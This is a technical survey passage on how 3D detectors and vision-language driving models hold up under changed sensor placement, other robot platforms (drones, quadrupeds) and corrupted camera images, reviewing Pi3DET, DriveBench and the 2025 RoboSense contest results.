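Tanaka and colleagues at the Japanese self-driving company TIER IV recorded data with a robotaxi and a robotic bus in the same region and labelled both sets by the same rules. The taxi has a 128-beam LiDAR on its roof and several small ones around it. The bus has LiDARs at the front, rear and front corners. The table shows how well the detector CenterPoint worked on the bus's data.

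| Training data | mAP, all classes | AP, buses on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 53.1 | 36.4 |
| Taxi, then 10% of the bus data | 61.8 | 70.9 |
| Taxi, then all of the bus data | 64.6 | 82.1 |
| Bus | 62.0 | – |
| Both together | 64.5 | 86.6 |
| Both together, then the bus data for selected layers | 65.6 | 89.5 |

A detector trained on the taxi's data scores 8.9 points lower on the bus than one trained on the bus's own data. A tenth of the bus data, at most about 1,300 labelled frames, recovers nearly all of that loss. For a company that can afford some labelling, labelling that many frames is cheaper and more certain than designing a detector for every possible layout. When Tanaka and colleagues instead fine-tuned the taxi's detector on labels made by another model, its score fell to 52.0, mainly because it found fewer pedestrians and bicycles.

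Sensor position doesn't explain the whole loss. The vehicles also carry different LiDARs, and the taxi's training data seem inadequate for learning to detect buses. Even on the taxi's test data, the detector trained on the taxi's data scored only 49.7 on buses, and adding the bus's training data raised this to 66.4. The taxi's detector lost little on cars, scoring 72.0 on the bus's data compared with 75.0 after joint training.

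### Moved cameras

Camera models can be just as sensitive to camera position. *UniDrive* (2024) reports that a camera version of BEVFusion trained on one camera layout was "nearly unusable" on others. In *BEVHeight++* (2023), small random changes in a camera's roll and pitch pushed depth-based detectors below 15% even on the easiest vehicles, although the software was given the camera's new angles.

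*Towards Viewpoint-Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving with 3D Foundation Model Priors* (Hashimoto, Goto and colleagues, 2026) measured how moving the cameras affects planning. It tested models that turn camera images directly into a planned path, using nuScenes images re-rendered as if the cameras had moved. The table gives the average distance in metres between the planned path and the human driver's path.

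| Model | Original | Tilted by −10° | 1 m higher | 0.7 m lower | Moved 1 m lengthwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.57 | 0.96 | 1.46 | 1.21 | 1.57 |
| VR-Drive | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| World4Drive | 0.48 | 0.64 | 1.06 | 5.01 | 7.10 |
| World4Drive with added 3D features | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 6.61 |

VR-Drive, the most stable of these models, trained on artificial views from many camera positions. The last row shows the method of Hashimoto and colleagues, which adds features from a large pre-trained depth network and needs no extra views. It helps when the cameras' height changes but hardly at all when they move forward or backward.

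They found that the new camera coordinates contributed far more to that failure than the new view did. The model uses each camera's position to compute a 3D location for every pixel, and it had trained with only one set of positions. When the team kept the images from the moved cameras but gave the model the original positions, which were now wrong, its error fell from 6.61 to 0.51 metres and its collision rate from 5.21% to 0.29%.

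The planning errors are a poor guide to how well a car would drive. AD-MLP, a model that uses only the car's own motion and no images, has the lowest error in every condition, at 0.29 metres. The large increases in error still show that a model can fail when its cameras move.

Evidence from real recordings also favours varied viewpoints in training. *Towards Domain Generalization for Multi-view 3D Object Detection in Bird-Eye-View* (2023) tested camera detectors trained on nuScenes on two other driving datasets, Waymo and Lyft. Randomly rotating the training views sideways helped on Waymo, where the cameras point in different directions from those in nuScenes. Randomly tilting the views helped greatly on Lyft, probably because its cameras sit at a different height.

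## From cars to drones and quadrupeds: Pi3DET and a 2025 contest

Moving a detector to another kind of robot changes both the sensor's viewpoint and how it moves. A four-legged robot, or quadruped, looks up at parked cars and sways as it walks, while a drone looks down on them and tilts whenever it speeds up or turns. Labelled recordings from such robots are rare, so researchers try to train detectors on data from cars and transfer them to these robots.

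### The Pi3DET dataset

Pi3DET is the first public dataset with 3D bounding boxes from cars, drones and quadrupeds. In *Perspective-Invariant 3D Object Detection*, Liang, Kong and colleagues (2025) built it by labelling vehicles and pedestrians in M3ED, an existing set of recordings from all three platforms. Each platform carried a 64-beam LiDAR with the same vertical field of view, so the type of sensor doesn't explain the differences between the platforms' data.

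| | Car | Drone | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings (day, night) | 4, 4 | 4, 3 | 8, 2 |
| Labelled frames | 32,193 | 7,052 | 12,300 |
| Vehicle boxes | 131,911 | 14,534 | 5,982 |
| Pedestrian boxes | 88,986 | 1,272 | 14,551 |
| Where most laser points lie | Slightly below the sensor | Far below it | Above it |
| Sideways and forward tilt | Under 5° | Up to 20° | Up to 20° |

The platforms' surroundings differ as much as their viewpoints. Six of the ten quadruped recordings, made in places such as a skatepark and under bridges, contain no vehicles. Two daytime recordings of car parks supply 82% of the drone's vehicle boxes, so a score for detecting cars from the drone mostly reflects performance in car parks.

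Typical vehicles are 4 to 5 metres long in the recordings from all three platforms, although the car's recordings also include buses and trams longer than 10 metres. Differences in car size, which caused much of the trouble when detectors trained in Germany were tested in the United States, should therefore matter less here.

Six existing detectors generated the initial boxes. Software then merged the boxes and tracked them over time, and three annotators spent about 500 hours correcting the results. The detectors included PV-RCNN and Voxel R-CNN, which Liang and colleagues later used in their main tests. Those two may have a slight advantage if the annotators left some of the generated boxes unchanged.

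### What a 10-degree tilt does

A LiDAR detector usually discards points outside a fixed region. In the Pi3DET tests, this region extends 75.2 metres in each horizontal direction, but only from 2 metres below the ground to 4 metres above it. If a robot tips its nose up by 10° and the software does not correct for this, a point on flat ground at distance d ahead appears at a height of

z = −d × sin(10°)

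A point 30 metres away appears at a height of −5.2 metres, more than 3 metres below the region. The ground falls below the region beyond about 11.5 metres, and a car 1.6 metres tall is entirely below it beyond about 21 metres. If the robot tips its nose down instead, the point 30 metres away appears 5.2 metres too high, above the top of the region. Liang and colleagues report that a 10° tilt can cut the useful range to less than 20 metres.

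A taller region would keep these points, but the cars would still appear at heights and angles that were not in the detector's training data.

### How much accuracy car-trained detectors lose

Liang and colleagues trained 18 detectors on one recording from the car and tested them on other recordings from all three platforms. The table gives average precision on vehicles for three of them. A detection counts only if the predicted and true 3D boxes overlap by at least a set threshold, either 50% or 70%.

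| Detector | Car, 50% | Quadruped, 50% | Drone, 50% | Car, 70% | Quadruped, 70% | Drone, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars (pillars) | 59.9 | 37.5 | 49.0 | 44.3 | 14.5 | 27.0 |
| IA-SSD (points) | 57.6 | 56.7 | 60.1 | 34.9 | 24.9 | 35.8 |
| PV-RCNN++ (voxels and points) | 67.2 | 48.0 | 60.1 | 57.0 | 22.4 | 40.1 |
| PV-RCNN++ with random tilts in training | 65.9 | 59.2 | 67.4 | 56.6 | 31.1 | 47.9 |

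On the quadruped, PV-RCNN++ scores 29% lower than on the car under the looser overlap rule and 61% lower under the stricter one. It still finds many of the vehicles but draws their boxes inaccurately.

IA-SSD scores almost the same on all three platforms under the looser rule. Liang and colleagues conclude that point-based detectors handle new viewpoints better. But the test recordings show different scenes for each platform, so the gaps between columns don't measure the effect of the platform alone. IA-SSD scores higher on the drone than on the car it was trained for, which suggests that the drone's scenes are easier in some respects.

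### Adapting a detector with Pi3DET-Net

Liang and colleagues also developed an adaptation method, Pi3DET-Net, which uses labelled scans from a car and unlabelled scans from the new platform:

1. Tilt each car scan by small random angles during training. This is jitter augmentation.
2. Train a small extra network to predict those angles, so that the detector's features carry information about tilt.
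3. Level the new platform's scans using the robot's measured pose, and shift them to the height of a car's sensor.
4. Run the detector on the levelled scans and use its confident predictions as labels for further training.
5. Train the detector to produce similar features for objects on both platforms.

For step 5, the method describes each object's features by a mean μ and a spread σ, and penalises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the source platform S and the target platform T. For a single feature, this is

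KL = ln(σ_T / σ_S) + [σ_S² + (μ_S − μ_T)²] / (2σ_T²) − 1/2

The penalty is zero when the two distributions match. If the spreads are equal but the means lie two spreads apart, it is 2.

The next table shows how the parts of the method affected Voxel R-CNN, in average precision on vehicles at 50% overlap.

| Version | Car → drone | Car → quadruped |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the car only | 52.5 | 44.2 |
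| Jitter only | 59.5 | 47.0 |
| Levelling only | 59.5 | 49.5 |
| Jitter and levelling | 60.7 | 51.5 |
| With feature alignment as well | 66.3 | 58.9 |
| With tilt prediction as well (full method) | 67.8 | 60.3 |

On the drone, jitter and levelling together do little better than either one alone, probably because both address the same problem. Feature alignment appears to bring the largest gain, but the table has no row for training on predicted labels, so some of that gain may come from that step.

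The right amount of jitter depends on the platform. With PV-RCNN at 70% overlap, random tilts of up to 5° raised the score on the quadruped from 26.8 to 30.0 but lowered it on the drone from 36.6 to 34.7. Tilts of up to 3° worked best for the drone, and tilts of up to 8° hurt performance on both platforms because they pushed more points out of the detection region. Choosing the best angle by comparing these scores requires labelled data from the new platform, which the method is supposed to do without.

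Averaged across the drone, the quadruped and two detectors, the full method raised average precision at 70% overlap from 33.0 to 44.8 when the training data came from nuScenes, and from 33.2 to 45.2 when they came from Pi3DET's own car. (The paper's introduction presents the gains of 11.84 and 12.03 points as results for the drone and the quadruped, but each is the average for one set of training data.) The two sources gave nearly equal results even though nuScenes was recorded in other cities with a 32-beam LiDAR. The change of platform may therefore matter more here than the choice of car dataset.

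Detectors trained on labelled scans from the new platforms averaged only 43.2, probably because those training sets are small. Adding the labelled car data raised the average to 47.9, so the adapted detectors still had room to improve.

Transfer from the quadruped to the drone was much harder. PV-RCNN scored 27.9 at 50% overlap without adaptation and 47.6 with it, compared with 66.1 after training on labelled drone data. The quadruped records cars from a low angle and the drone records them from above, and the quadruped's recordings contain few vehicles.

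### Self-training and its errors

Step 4 of Pi3DET-Net is a form of self-training, and the predictions that it uses as labels are called pseudo-labels. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *ST3D*, developed a widely used version for 3D detection:

1. Train a detector on labelled source data, while randomly enlarging and shrinking the objects so that it doesn't depend on their usual size.
2. Run it on unlabelled target scans. Treat high-scoring boxes as real objects, low-scoring ones as background, and ignore those in between.
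3. Combine the new pseudo-labels with those from earlier rounds, so that one bad prediction has less influence.
4. Train the detector on these labels, making the scans gradually harder through augmentation.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the improved detector.

*ST3D++* (2021) uses a better measure of label quality and mixes labelled source scans into the later training, which helps to counteract wrong pseudo-labels.

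Self-training can also make errors worse. Suppose the threshold is 0.7 and the detector mistakes a bush for a car, with a score of 0.8. The bush becomes a labelled car, and training on it makes the detector more confident about similar bushes. A real car with a score of 0.1 becomes background, and the detector learns to ignore cars like it. Boxes that are always slightly too high can also pass the threshold in every round, because nothing in the target data corrects them.

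Confident predictions are often wrong when an object has few laser points. *SimFuse3D* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checked the pseudo-labels of a detector transferred from a car to a drone. It found that 93.4% of boxes with at least 31 points overlapped a real vehicle by half or more, compared with 76.2% of boxes with 15 points or fewer.

The random scaling in step 1 can also do harm. When Liang and colleagues trained PV-RCNN on nuScenes and tested it on Pi3DET's car recordings before any self-training, scaling lowered its average precision from 30.2 to 12.0. The detector trained with scaling also kept changing its predictions across consecutive scans of a stationary scene, so they would have made poor pseudo-labels.

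### The RoboSense cross-platform track

One track of the 2025 RoboSense Challenge used Pi3DET. Teams received labelled scans from the car, along with unlabelled scans from the drone in the first phase and from the quadruped in the second. According to Liang and colleagues, the data came as single frames, each with a front camera image and only the laser points inside the camera's view. Teams therefore could not simply merge successive sweeps, a technique that had helped greatly in the sensor placement track.

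The first phase scored only car detection. The second phase's score was the mean of the average precision for cars and pedestrians at 50% overlap. The table shows the second-phase results of the five teams whose methods Kong and colleagues describe.

| Team | Mean | Cars, 50% | Cars, 70% | Pedestrians, 50% | Main methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visionary | 58.54 | 64.17 | 25.36 | 52.92 | Ground-plane alignment, pre-training on six datasets |
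| Point Loom | 55.66 | 56.30 | 29.27 | 55.02 | Tilted training scans, self-training, a separate model for each class |
| Hunter | 55.61 | 56.14 | 26.44 | 55.07 | Self-training guided by segmentation |
| DUTLu_group | 54.29 | 58.76 | 30.89 | 49.81 | Jitter, self-training |
| TeamArcN | 43.95 | 36.59 | 17.40 | 51.31 | Adversarial feature alignment |
| Baseline (corrected) | 35.01 | 28.53 | – | 41.49 | PV-RCNN with *ST3D++* |

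The official results table lists the baseline's mean score as 45.07, but the class scores it lists, 52.65 for cars and 41.49 for pedestrians, average 47.07. Elsewhere, Kong and colleagues report 45.07 as the baseline's score for cars in the drone phase, and give its quadruped scores as 28.53 for cars and 41.49 for pedestrians. The quadruped scores average 35.01, which fits the other results better. TeamArcN, for example, reports beating the baseline on both classes, which would be impossible if the baseline had scored 52.65 on cars. The winner therefore led the baseline by about 23.5 points.

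### The winner: a level ground plane and six more datasets

Visionary's method first estimates where the ground is, then rotates the scan until the ground is level. It uses RANSAC, a standard way to fit a shape to data with many outliers. To find a plane, RANSAC works as follows:

1. Pick three points at random and compute the plane through them.
2. Count how many other points lie close to that plane.
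3. Repeat many times and keep the plane with the most points.

The method then rotates and shifts the whole scan so that this plane is horizontal and at a standard height, runs the detector, and moves the predicted boxes back. In the earlier example, the rotation and shift would raise the point 30 metres ahead from −5.2 metres to ground level.

Unlike the levelling step in Pi3DET-Net, this approach does not need a measurement of the robot's pose, but it does need a visible, roughly flat piece of ground. On a staircase or next to a large wall, the plane with the most points may not be the ground.

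Visionary pre-trained its detector on six driving datasets (Waymo, nuScenes, ONCE, PandaSet, Lyft and Argoverse 2), then fine-tuned it on the contest's car data. It also used test-time augmentation, with rotated, flipped and rescaled copies of each scan. Fine-tuning added 2.99 points and ground alignment added 5.09, although Kong and colleagues don't say which platform these gains were measured on. If the 5.09-point gain was on the quadruped, the team would have scored about 53.5 there without alignment and finished behind DUTLu_group.

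Kong and colleagues conclude that correcting the geometry is not enough unless the detector is also adapted to the new platform's data. But they mention no training on drone or quadruped scans in their account of the winning method. With enough varied training data from cars, careful levelling may reduce the need for self-training.

### Jitter combined with self-training

The best evidence on jitter and self-training comes from DUTLu_group's own report, *Towards Cross-Platform Generalization* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The group tested both techniques on several detectors transferred from the car to the quadruped. All scores are average precision at 50% overlap.

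| Detector | Class | Car data only | With jitter | With jitter and self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PV-RCNN++ | Cars | 29.4 | 43.9 | 54.7 |
| PV-RCNN++ | Pedestrians | 14.9 | 46.8 | 48.3 |
| Voxel R-CNN | Cars | 27.0 | 40.5 | 45.4 |
| Voxel R-CNN | Pedestrians | 28.4 | 45.2 | 48.0 |
| PointRCNN | Cars | 46.3 | 46.0 | 46.5 |
| PointRCNN | Pedestrians | 41.2 | 41.0 | 27.9 |

For PV-RCNN++, jitter adds 14.5 points on cars and self-training another 10.8, which Kong and colleagues report as 11.0. On pedestrians, jitter adds almost 32 points and self-training only 1.4. Switching to box proposals based on templates of several sizes and orientations then raised the car score to 58.8.

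Jitter rotates the points and the centre of each box but leaves the box itself upright, so at 5° the ends of a 4.5-metre car shift by about 20 centimetres relative to its box. The gains suggest that this mismatch does little harm at the 50% overlap threshold.

Jitter doesn't improve the point-based PointRCNN, and self-training lowers its performance on pedestrians by 13 points. Feng and colleagues don't explain the drop, but errors in the pseudo-labels could have caused it. In the contest's second phase, the team accepted pedestrian boxes with scores as low as 0.55, compared with 0.85 for cars.

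Without any adaptation, PointRCNN averages 43.7 over the two classes. That is well above the contest baseline, which used self-training, and almost equal to TeamArcN's final score. The choice of detector can therefore matter more than the choice of adaptation method.

### Other ways to adapt

Hunter checked the pseudo-labels with a second network, also trained on car data, that assigns a class to each laser point. The method can keep a low-scoring box as a pseudo-label if this network marks the points inside as a car, and can discard a high-scoring box if the network finds no car points in it. The check works best if the two networks make different mistakes, but both learned from the same scans. The team also used GBlobs, the description of local shape that won the placement track, and merged several saved versions of its detector at test time.

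Point Loom trained separate detectors for cars and pedestrians, using self-training and randomly tilted scans. It also gave extra weight to scenes that were rare in the car data, such as car parks. At test time, it ran the detectors on each scan at three heights, shifted by 0.4 metres for cars and 0.6 metres for pedestrians, and merged the results.

TeamArcN avoided pseudo-labels altogether. Its method, adversarial feature alignment, adds a network called a discriminator, which tries to tell from a detector's features and predictions whether a scan came from the car or the new platform. The detector learns to find objects and to fool the discriminator at the same time. Training changes the features in the direction that reduces

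L = detection loss − λ × discriminator loss

The minus sign rewards features that make the discriminator fail. The weight λ starts at zero and rises to 0.1 so that this term does not disturb the detector too much at first.

TeamArcN, which used feature alignment, beat the baseline on both platforms, but the three teams that used self-training scored more than 10 points higher on the quadruped. Kong and colleagues still present TeamArcN's results as evidence that feature alignment has advantages over pseudo-labels. TeamArcN also used IA-SSD, which had performed well on new platforms without adaptation in Liang and colleagues' tests. Kong and colleagues give no score for IA-SSD on the contest data without the alignment, so IA-SSD's contribution is unknown.

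### What the ranking measures

The ranking compares complete systems. Visionary used labelled data from six more datasets, and several teams merged predictions from different models or from altered versions of a scan. Both methods can raise accuracy on any platform, though a small robot may not have the computing power to merge predictions. As with RoboDrive, the published results don't show how much of a team's lead comes from better detection in general.

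The ranking also depends on how much overlap the scoring rule requires between predicted and true boxes. Visionary won because of its lead on cars at 50% overlap. At 70%, it scored 25.4 on cars, behind Hunter, Point Loom and the leader, DUTLu_group, at 30.9. Visionary's detector found more cars but placed or sized their boxes less accurately. It might still be the better choice for a robot that only has to avoid cars, but passing close to them requires accurate boxes.

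In the contest's drone retrieval track, models had to find the aerial image that matched a written description, in scenes absent from their training data. The winning team, TeleAI, ranked the correct image first for 38.3% of the descriptions, compared with 25.4% for the baseline.

### Later work

Researchers have also begun to study platform changes with event cameras, which record changes in brightness at each pixel instead of complete images. *EventFly* (2025) studies how to transfer event-camera perception from ground vehicles to drones. The M3ED recordings that Pi3DET is based on include event-camera data from all three platforms.

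*SimFuse3D*, published in September 2026, tries to repair pseudo-labels instead of only filtering them. A box may be in the right place but contain only a few points from one side of a car, or many points from the background. Training on such a box gives the detector a misleading example of what a car looks like. The method of Lin and colleagues replaces the points:

1. Store the laser points of every labelled car in the source data.
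2. For each pseudo-label, find the stored car with the most similar pattern of points.
3. Rotate that car so that the robot's LiDAR would see it from a similar direction, and place it where the pseudo-label is.
4. Remove points outside set viewing angles, then use the rest in place of the original points.
5. If no stored car is similar enough, keep the original points and give less weight to boxes with low scores.

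The repair raised Voxel R-CNN's average precision at 50% overlap from 61.2 with Pi3DET-Net to 65.4 when the detector moved from Pi3DET's car to the quadruped. Replacing the points gave slightly more than half of the gain, and weighting the boxes gave the rest. On the drone, the score rose from 65.6 to 69.4. The repair happens only during training, so the finished detector runs as fast as before.

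Lin and colleagues put the reprinted scores of detectors trained on labelled target data in the wrong columns, so their tables don't show how much room for improvement remains. Their drone test also contains 5,896 vehicles, the same number as one daytime recording of a car park. If that recording is the whole test, the gain on the drone may not carry over to other places.

Vehicles with few laser points are still the main weakness. Of those with 15 points or fewer, the new method found 36.6% from the drone, up from 29.4%, but only 11.5% from the quadruped, up from 9.5%. From either platform, it found about 86% of vehicles with at least 31 points.

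## Driving questions answered from damaged images: DriveBench and a 2025 contest

Some developers want driving systems to include vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and answer in text. VLMs are trained on huge collections of text and images, so they may cope with situations too rare to appear in any driving dataset. They can also explain why a car should brake. But a warning about a pedestrian is useless if the model would give the same warning with the cameras off.

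In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) asked 12 vision-language models questions about damaged images. Their benchmark, DriveBench, uses 200 moments from DriveLM, a set of questions and reference answers about nuScenes scenes.

| Task | Typical question | Form of answer | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Is the car at this position in the rear image going ahead, turning left or turning right? | Half multiple choice, half written | 400 |
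| Prediction | Which object should the car notice first when it reaches its next possible location? | Written | 61 |
| Planning | Which actions could lead to a collision with this object? | Written | 600 |
| Behaviour | How will the car itself steer, and how fast will it go? | Multiple choice | 200 |

Each moment has six camera images, each in one clean and 15 corrupted versions, for 19,200 images in all. The corruptions include most of those in RoboBEV, along with rain, water on the lens and video transmission errors. In a seventeenth setting, the models get only black images and have to rely on the text. Further questions about the corruptions themselves bring the total to 20,498 question-answer pairs.

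### Scores without images

The table shows scores out of 100, which another language model assigned. The averages cover all 12 models.

| Task | Average, clean | Average, corrupted | Average, no image | GPT-4o, clean | GPT-4o, corrupted | GPT-4o, no image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 24.3 | 23.6 | 23.0 | 35.4 | 35.3 | 36.5 |
| Prediction | 40.7 | 37.8 | 24.4 | 51.3 | 49.9 | 49.1 |
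| Planning | 51.9 | 52.2 | 47.4 | 75.8 | 75.4 | 73.2 |
| Behaviour | 38.6 | 37.0 | 29.6 | 45.4 | 44.3 | 50.0 |

Such small losses under corruption are a bad sign here. GPT-4o scores about as well with no image at all, so it wasn't using the information that fog removes. For an object detector, losses this small would be an excellent result.

The usual resilience rate, the share of the clean score that a model keeps, hides this problem. Subtracting the score without images gives a better idea of how much useful vision survives:

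share of visual gain kept = (corrupted − no image) / (clean − no image)

On prediction, the models keep 93% of their average clean score but only 82% of the part that the images contributed. The images contributed nothing to GPT-4o's perception score.

The same pattern appears in multiple-choice accuracy, which doesn't require a language model as judge. GPT-4o answered 59.0% of the perception questions correctly with clean images and 59.5% with black ones. People got 93.3% right on clean images and did much worse on corrupted ones, so the corruptions hide useful information. *HumanVQA* (2026) found the same problem outside driving, with models scoring 57–94% on image questions and 49–60% when the image was withheld.

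Models can pick up clues from the wording of a question. DriveBench questions often name the camera that shows an object and give the object's pixel position, and a car on the left of a front-camera image may be more likely to be moving in one direction than another. Xie and colleagues found that one model, Qwen2-VL-7B, gave answers that varied with these coordinates even when it had no image.

The claim that scores without images stay close to the clean scores does not hold for every model. The larger Qwen2-VL-72B falls from 49.4 to 5.6 on prediction and from 60.0% to 23.5% accuracy on perception questions. The latter is below the 33% expected from guessing, so the model probably often declined to choose. Declining is the right response to a black image, but DriveBench counts it as wrong.

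### When "going straight" is nearly always right

A model that answers from habit scores especially well when one answer is very common. In DriveLM, "going straight" is the right answer to about 78.6% of the multiple-choice questions about the car's next move. A model that always gives this answer scores about 78.6% in clear weather, in fog and with the cameras off. Suppose a second model uses the images and gets 75% of the questions right, both when the car goes straight and when it turns. Its score is lower and would fall further in fog, so the benchmark would rank the first model higher for both accuracy and robustness. Averaging the accuracy on straight drives with the accuracy on turns reverses the order, giving the first model 50% and the second 75%.

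DriveBench uses a more balanced selection of questions to avoid this. On its behaviour questions, where random guessing would get 25% right, GPT-4o gets 25.5%, compared with 69.5% for people. Models may still do well on the perception questions by habit. Xie and colleagues favoured questions that GPT-4o could answer correctly, to make sure a single frame contained enough information, but this would also favour questions that GPT-4o answered correctly by habit.

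Many models can recognise damage if asked about it. LLaVA-1.5-7B correctly named the type of weather corruption in 69.7% of cases, although LLaVA-1.5 answered "going ahead" whatever the scene showed. When Xie and colleagues mentioned the corruption in the question, GPT-4o's accuracy fell for 14 of the 15 types. Some models became less certain or replied that they could not tell, which would be useful in a car but lowers their benchmark score.

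### Another language model as judge

Written answers are harder to score because a correct answer can be worded in many ways. Older measures such as ROUGE-L count the words an answer shares with the reference answer. DriveLM's own model, fine-tuned on answers of this kind, leads on ROUGE-L but trails GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL-72B when a language model scores the answers. It seems to have learned mainly how the reference answers are phrased.

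DriveBench uses GPT-3.5 Turbo to score each answer against a reference with a scoring guide, but the model is not given the image. In one example, the guide assigns 40 points for the correct action and 60 for reasoning, confidence, safety awareness and clarity, so an answer can earn many points for sounding sensible.

This favors answers that would suit almost any street. Asked about a badly blurred image, GPT-4o described "a vehicle in the center of the image" and warned against sudden acceleration and lane changes. The judge gave this answer 87 out of 100. The judge's scores also depend on how much information it is given. It gave another answer 86 with only the guide and the reference, 65 when the question was added, and 60 when a description of the object was added as well.

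Yu, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts*, found two more problems when they entered the RoboSense contest. Longer answers tended to score higher, so they instructed the model to write "long, detailed, and descriptive" ones. In multiple choice, the scoring software marked the letter "A" alone as wrong but accepted "A" followed by the text of the option.

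### The RoboSense language track

The 2025 RoboSense Challenge used similar questions, with clean images in the first phase and corrupted ones in the second, which counted for 80% of the final score. The table shows second-phase results, in percent, for the five winning teams and the baseline, Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Team | Perception, multiple choice | Prediction, multiple choice | Naming the corruption | Objects, written answers | Phase total | Final score |
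|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TQL | 53.1 | 69.9 | 100.0 | 57.7 | 60.4 | 61.0 |
| UCAS-CSU | 84.7 | 51.5 | 99.0 | 50.1 | 56.8 | 58.6 |
| AutoRobots | 63.3 | 59.6 | 99.0 | 50.7 | 58.4 | 58.1 |
| CVML | 58.2 | 49.6 | 90.4 | 42.8 | 52.9 | 54.2 |
| UQMM | 70.4 | 65.5 | 51.9 | 41.5 | 54.1 | 53.9 |
| Baseline | 78.6 | 61.6 | 81.7 | 21.7 | 43.7 | 43.5 |

TQL won by 2.4 points and named the corruption correctly every time. Yet it scored only 53.06% on multiple-choice perception, compared with 78.6% for the baseline and 92.45% for TQL itself in the first phase. The percentages fit a test of 98 questions, so TQL got 52 right and the baseline 77, a gap too large to be luck. (The baseline's 78.6% matches the share of "going straight" answers in DriveLM only by coincidence.)

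A model can identify fog from the overall image, but to judge whether a distant car is turning it needs details that the fog may hide. This doesn't explain why TQL did so much worse than the baseline on the same images, and Kong and colleagues offer no explanation. The baseline may have favoured an answer that was common in this test, and TQL's training may have removed that bias. The baseline's score rose slightly from the clean phase to the corrupted one, which is consistent with this idea, but the questions also changed between phases.

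Yu and colleagues ran the baseline model on the prediction questions in five ways, adding various instructions and drawing guide lines on the images, and it scored exactly 61.56% every time. The model almost certainly answered without using the images, and probably gave the same answer to every question. If so, three of the five winning teams did worse on prediction than a system that ignores the images.

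Most of TQL's lead over the baseline therefore came from written answers, which a language model scored. Its weakness on multiple-choice perception lowered its total score only slightly, because the total weights each task by its number of questions and prediction seems to have had 861.

### How the methods work

UCAS-CSU's system sends each type of question to its own prompt, a method called prompt routing. Wu and Luo (2025), in *Enhancing Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving through Task-Specific Prompting and Spatial Reasoning*, describe the steps:

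1. A simple program reads the question's category and checks whether it refers to a particular object.
2. It picks a prompt written for that type of question, with examples and rules, such as that anything in a rear camera is behind the car.
3. It selects the images. For a question about one object, it adds an enlarged view of that object and may mark its position.
4. It sends everything to Qwen2.5-VL-72B and adjusts how much the model may vary its wording.

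On clean images, these changes raised the team's average from 53.8 to 70.9. Asking the model to reason before answering added 7.8 points, and the enlarged views and explanation of the camera layout added 7.1. Routing itself added only 1.3 and relied on category labels in the contest data, which a passenger's question wouldn't have.

The team showed the model a clean reference image to help it name the corruption. This raised its accuracy on that task from 96% to 100% but barely changed its other scores.

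TQL trained an 8-billion-parameter model on practice answers with step-by-step reasoning, written by a 14-billion-parameter model. The team then fine-tuned the smaller model on official and synthetic data, balanced across question types, and had several models vote on the answers.

The team UQMM trained its model on clean images and on all 15 types of corruption. RoboDrive had banned training on the test corruptions, but RoboSense evidently allowed it. Kong and colleagues write that this training made the model better at identifying corruptions, but it identified only 51.9% of them correctly, far fewer than the untrained baseline.

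Yu and colleagues asked their model the same question several times and took the most common answer, which raised its accuracy on first-phase prediction from 65.5% to 67.4%. Voting works best when errors are independent. The majority of five independent votes, each with a 65.5% chance of being right, would be correct about 77% of the time. The small gain suggests that the model mostly repeated the same mistakes, which voting can't correct.

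The teams report much higher totals than the official results. Wu and Luo report 72.9 for the second phase, compared with 56.8 in the official table, and Yu and colleagues report 67.4, compared with 52.9. Their scores for written answers nearly match the official ones, so almost all of the gap comes from multiple choice. On prediction, Wu and Luo report 95.5%, compared with 51.5% officially. Neither report explains the difference, which makes their largest claimed gains on prediction doubtful.

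### Object labels in the prompt

For the second phase, CVML, the team of Yu and colleagues, gave its model some of the answers by putting object labels from nuScenes in the prompt, along with the car's own speed and heading. One prompt listed a stopped car 28 metres away and a motorcycle without a rider at 7 metres. The team told the model that no other objects existed. It also drew the labelled 3D boxes on the damaged images, and Kong and colleagues report that it used map data too.

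Human annotators made these labels from undamaged recordings. If the list describes a car as "stopped", the model can report this correctly even when the image is black. A high score then shows that the model can use an accurate list of objects, but is little evidence that it can see through fog. In a real car, the list would have to come from a detector, which would miss objects in the same fog.

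Adding the labels (the boxes and object list) raised the team's own total only from 56.9 to 58.2, and CVML still finished fourth. Running the same prompts with black images would show how much the model relied on the labels, but Yu and colleagues report no such test. Their 96% accuracy under severe corruption is probably for naming the corruption, since their total on corrupted images was 67.4%.

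### Newer models in 2026

Newer models still show some of these tendencies. In *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026) asked six open models yes-or-no questions, such as whether the driver should turn on the headlights. InternVL3-8B was right 85.8% of the time when the correct answer was yes, but 67.4% when it was no. SmolVLM showed the opposite pattern, with 43.8% for yes and 85.8% for no. All six models did better on night scenes than on clear daytime scenes, possibly because cautious answers are more often right at night.

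When the team then added fog, rain or snow to clear images, each model changed between 13% and 39% of its answers. A higher figure isn't always better, because some answers should stay the same. Fog doesn't change which side of the road a car is on, for example. PaliGemma changed its answers most often but was right only 66.7% of the time on the original weather questions.

Whether image damage lowers a model's score depends on the questions. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models under glare, fog, blur and a partly blocked lens. On questions from French driving theory tests, Qwen3.5-9B scored 55.8% with clean images and 53.8–56.4% with damaged ones. On nuScenes questions that require finding and counting objects, its accuracy fell from 42.1% to 29.5% in glare. Without a control that leaves out the images,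 it is hard to tell whether the stable theory-test scores reflect robust vision or general knowledge of traffic rules.

The model's confidence did not fall with its accuracy. Calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, grew from 49.5 to 63.4 points in glare. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence stayed at about 92% while its accuracy dropped below 30%. A car's software could not use such scores to detect when to ignore the model.

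Both teams tested models with at most about 10 billion parameters. Mammen and colleagues chose this limit because a car needs fast answers from limited hardware. Much larger models may use images better.

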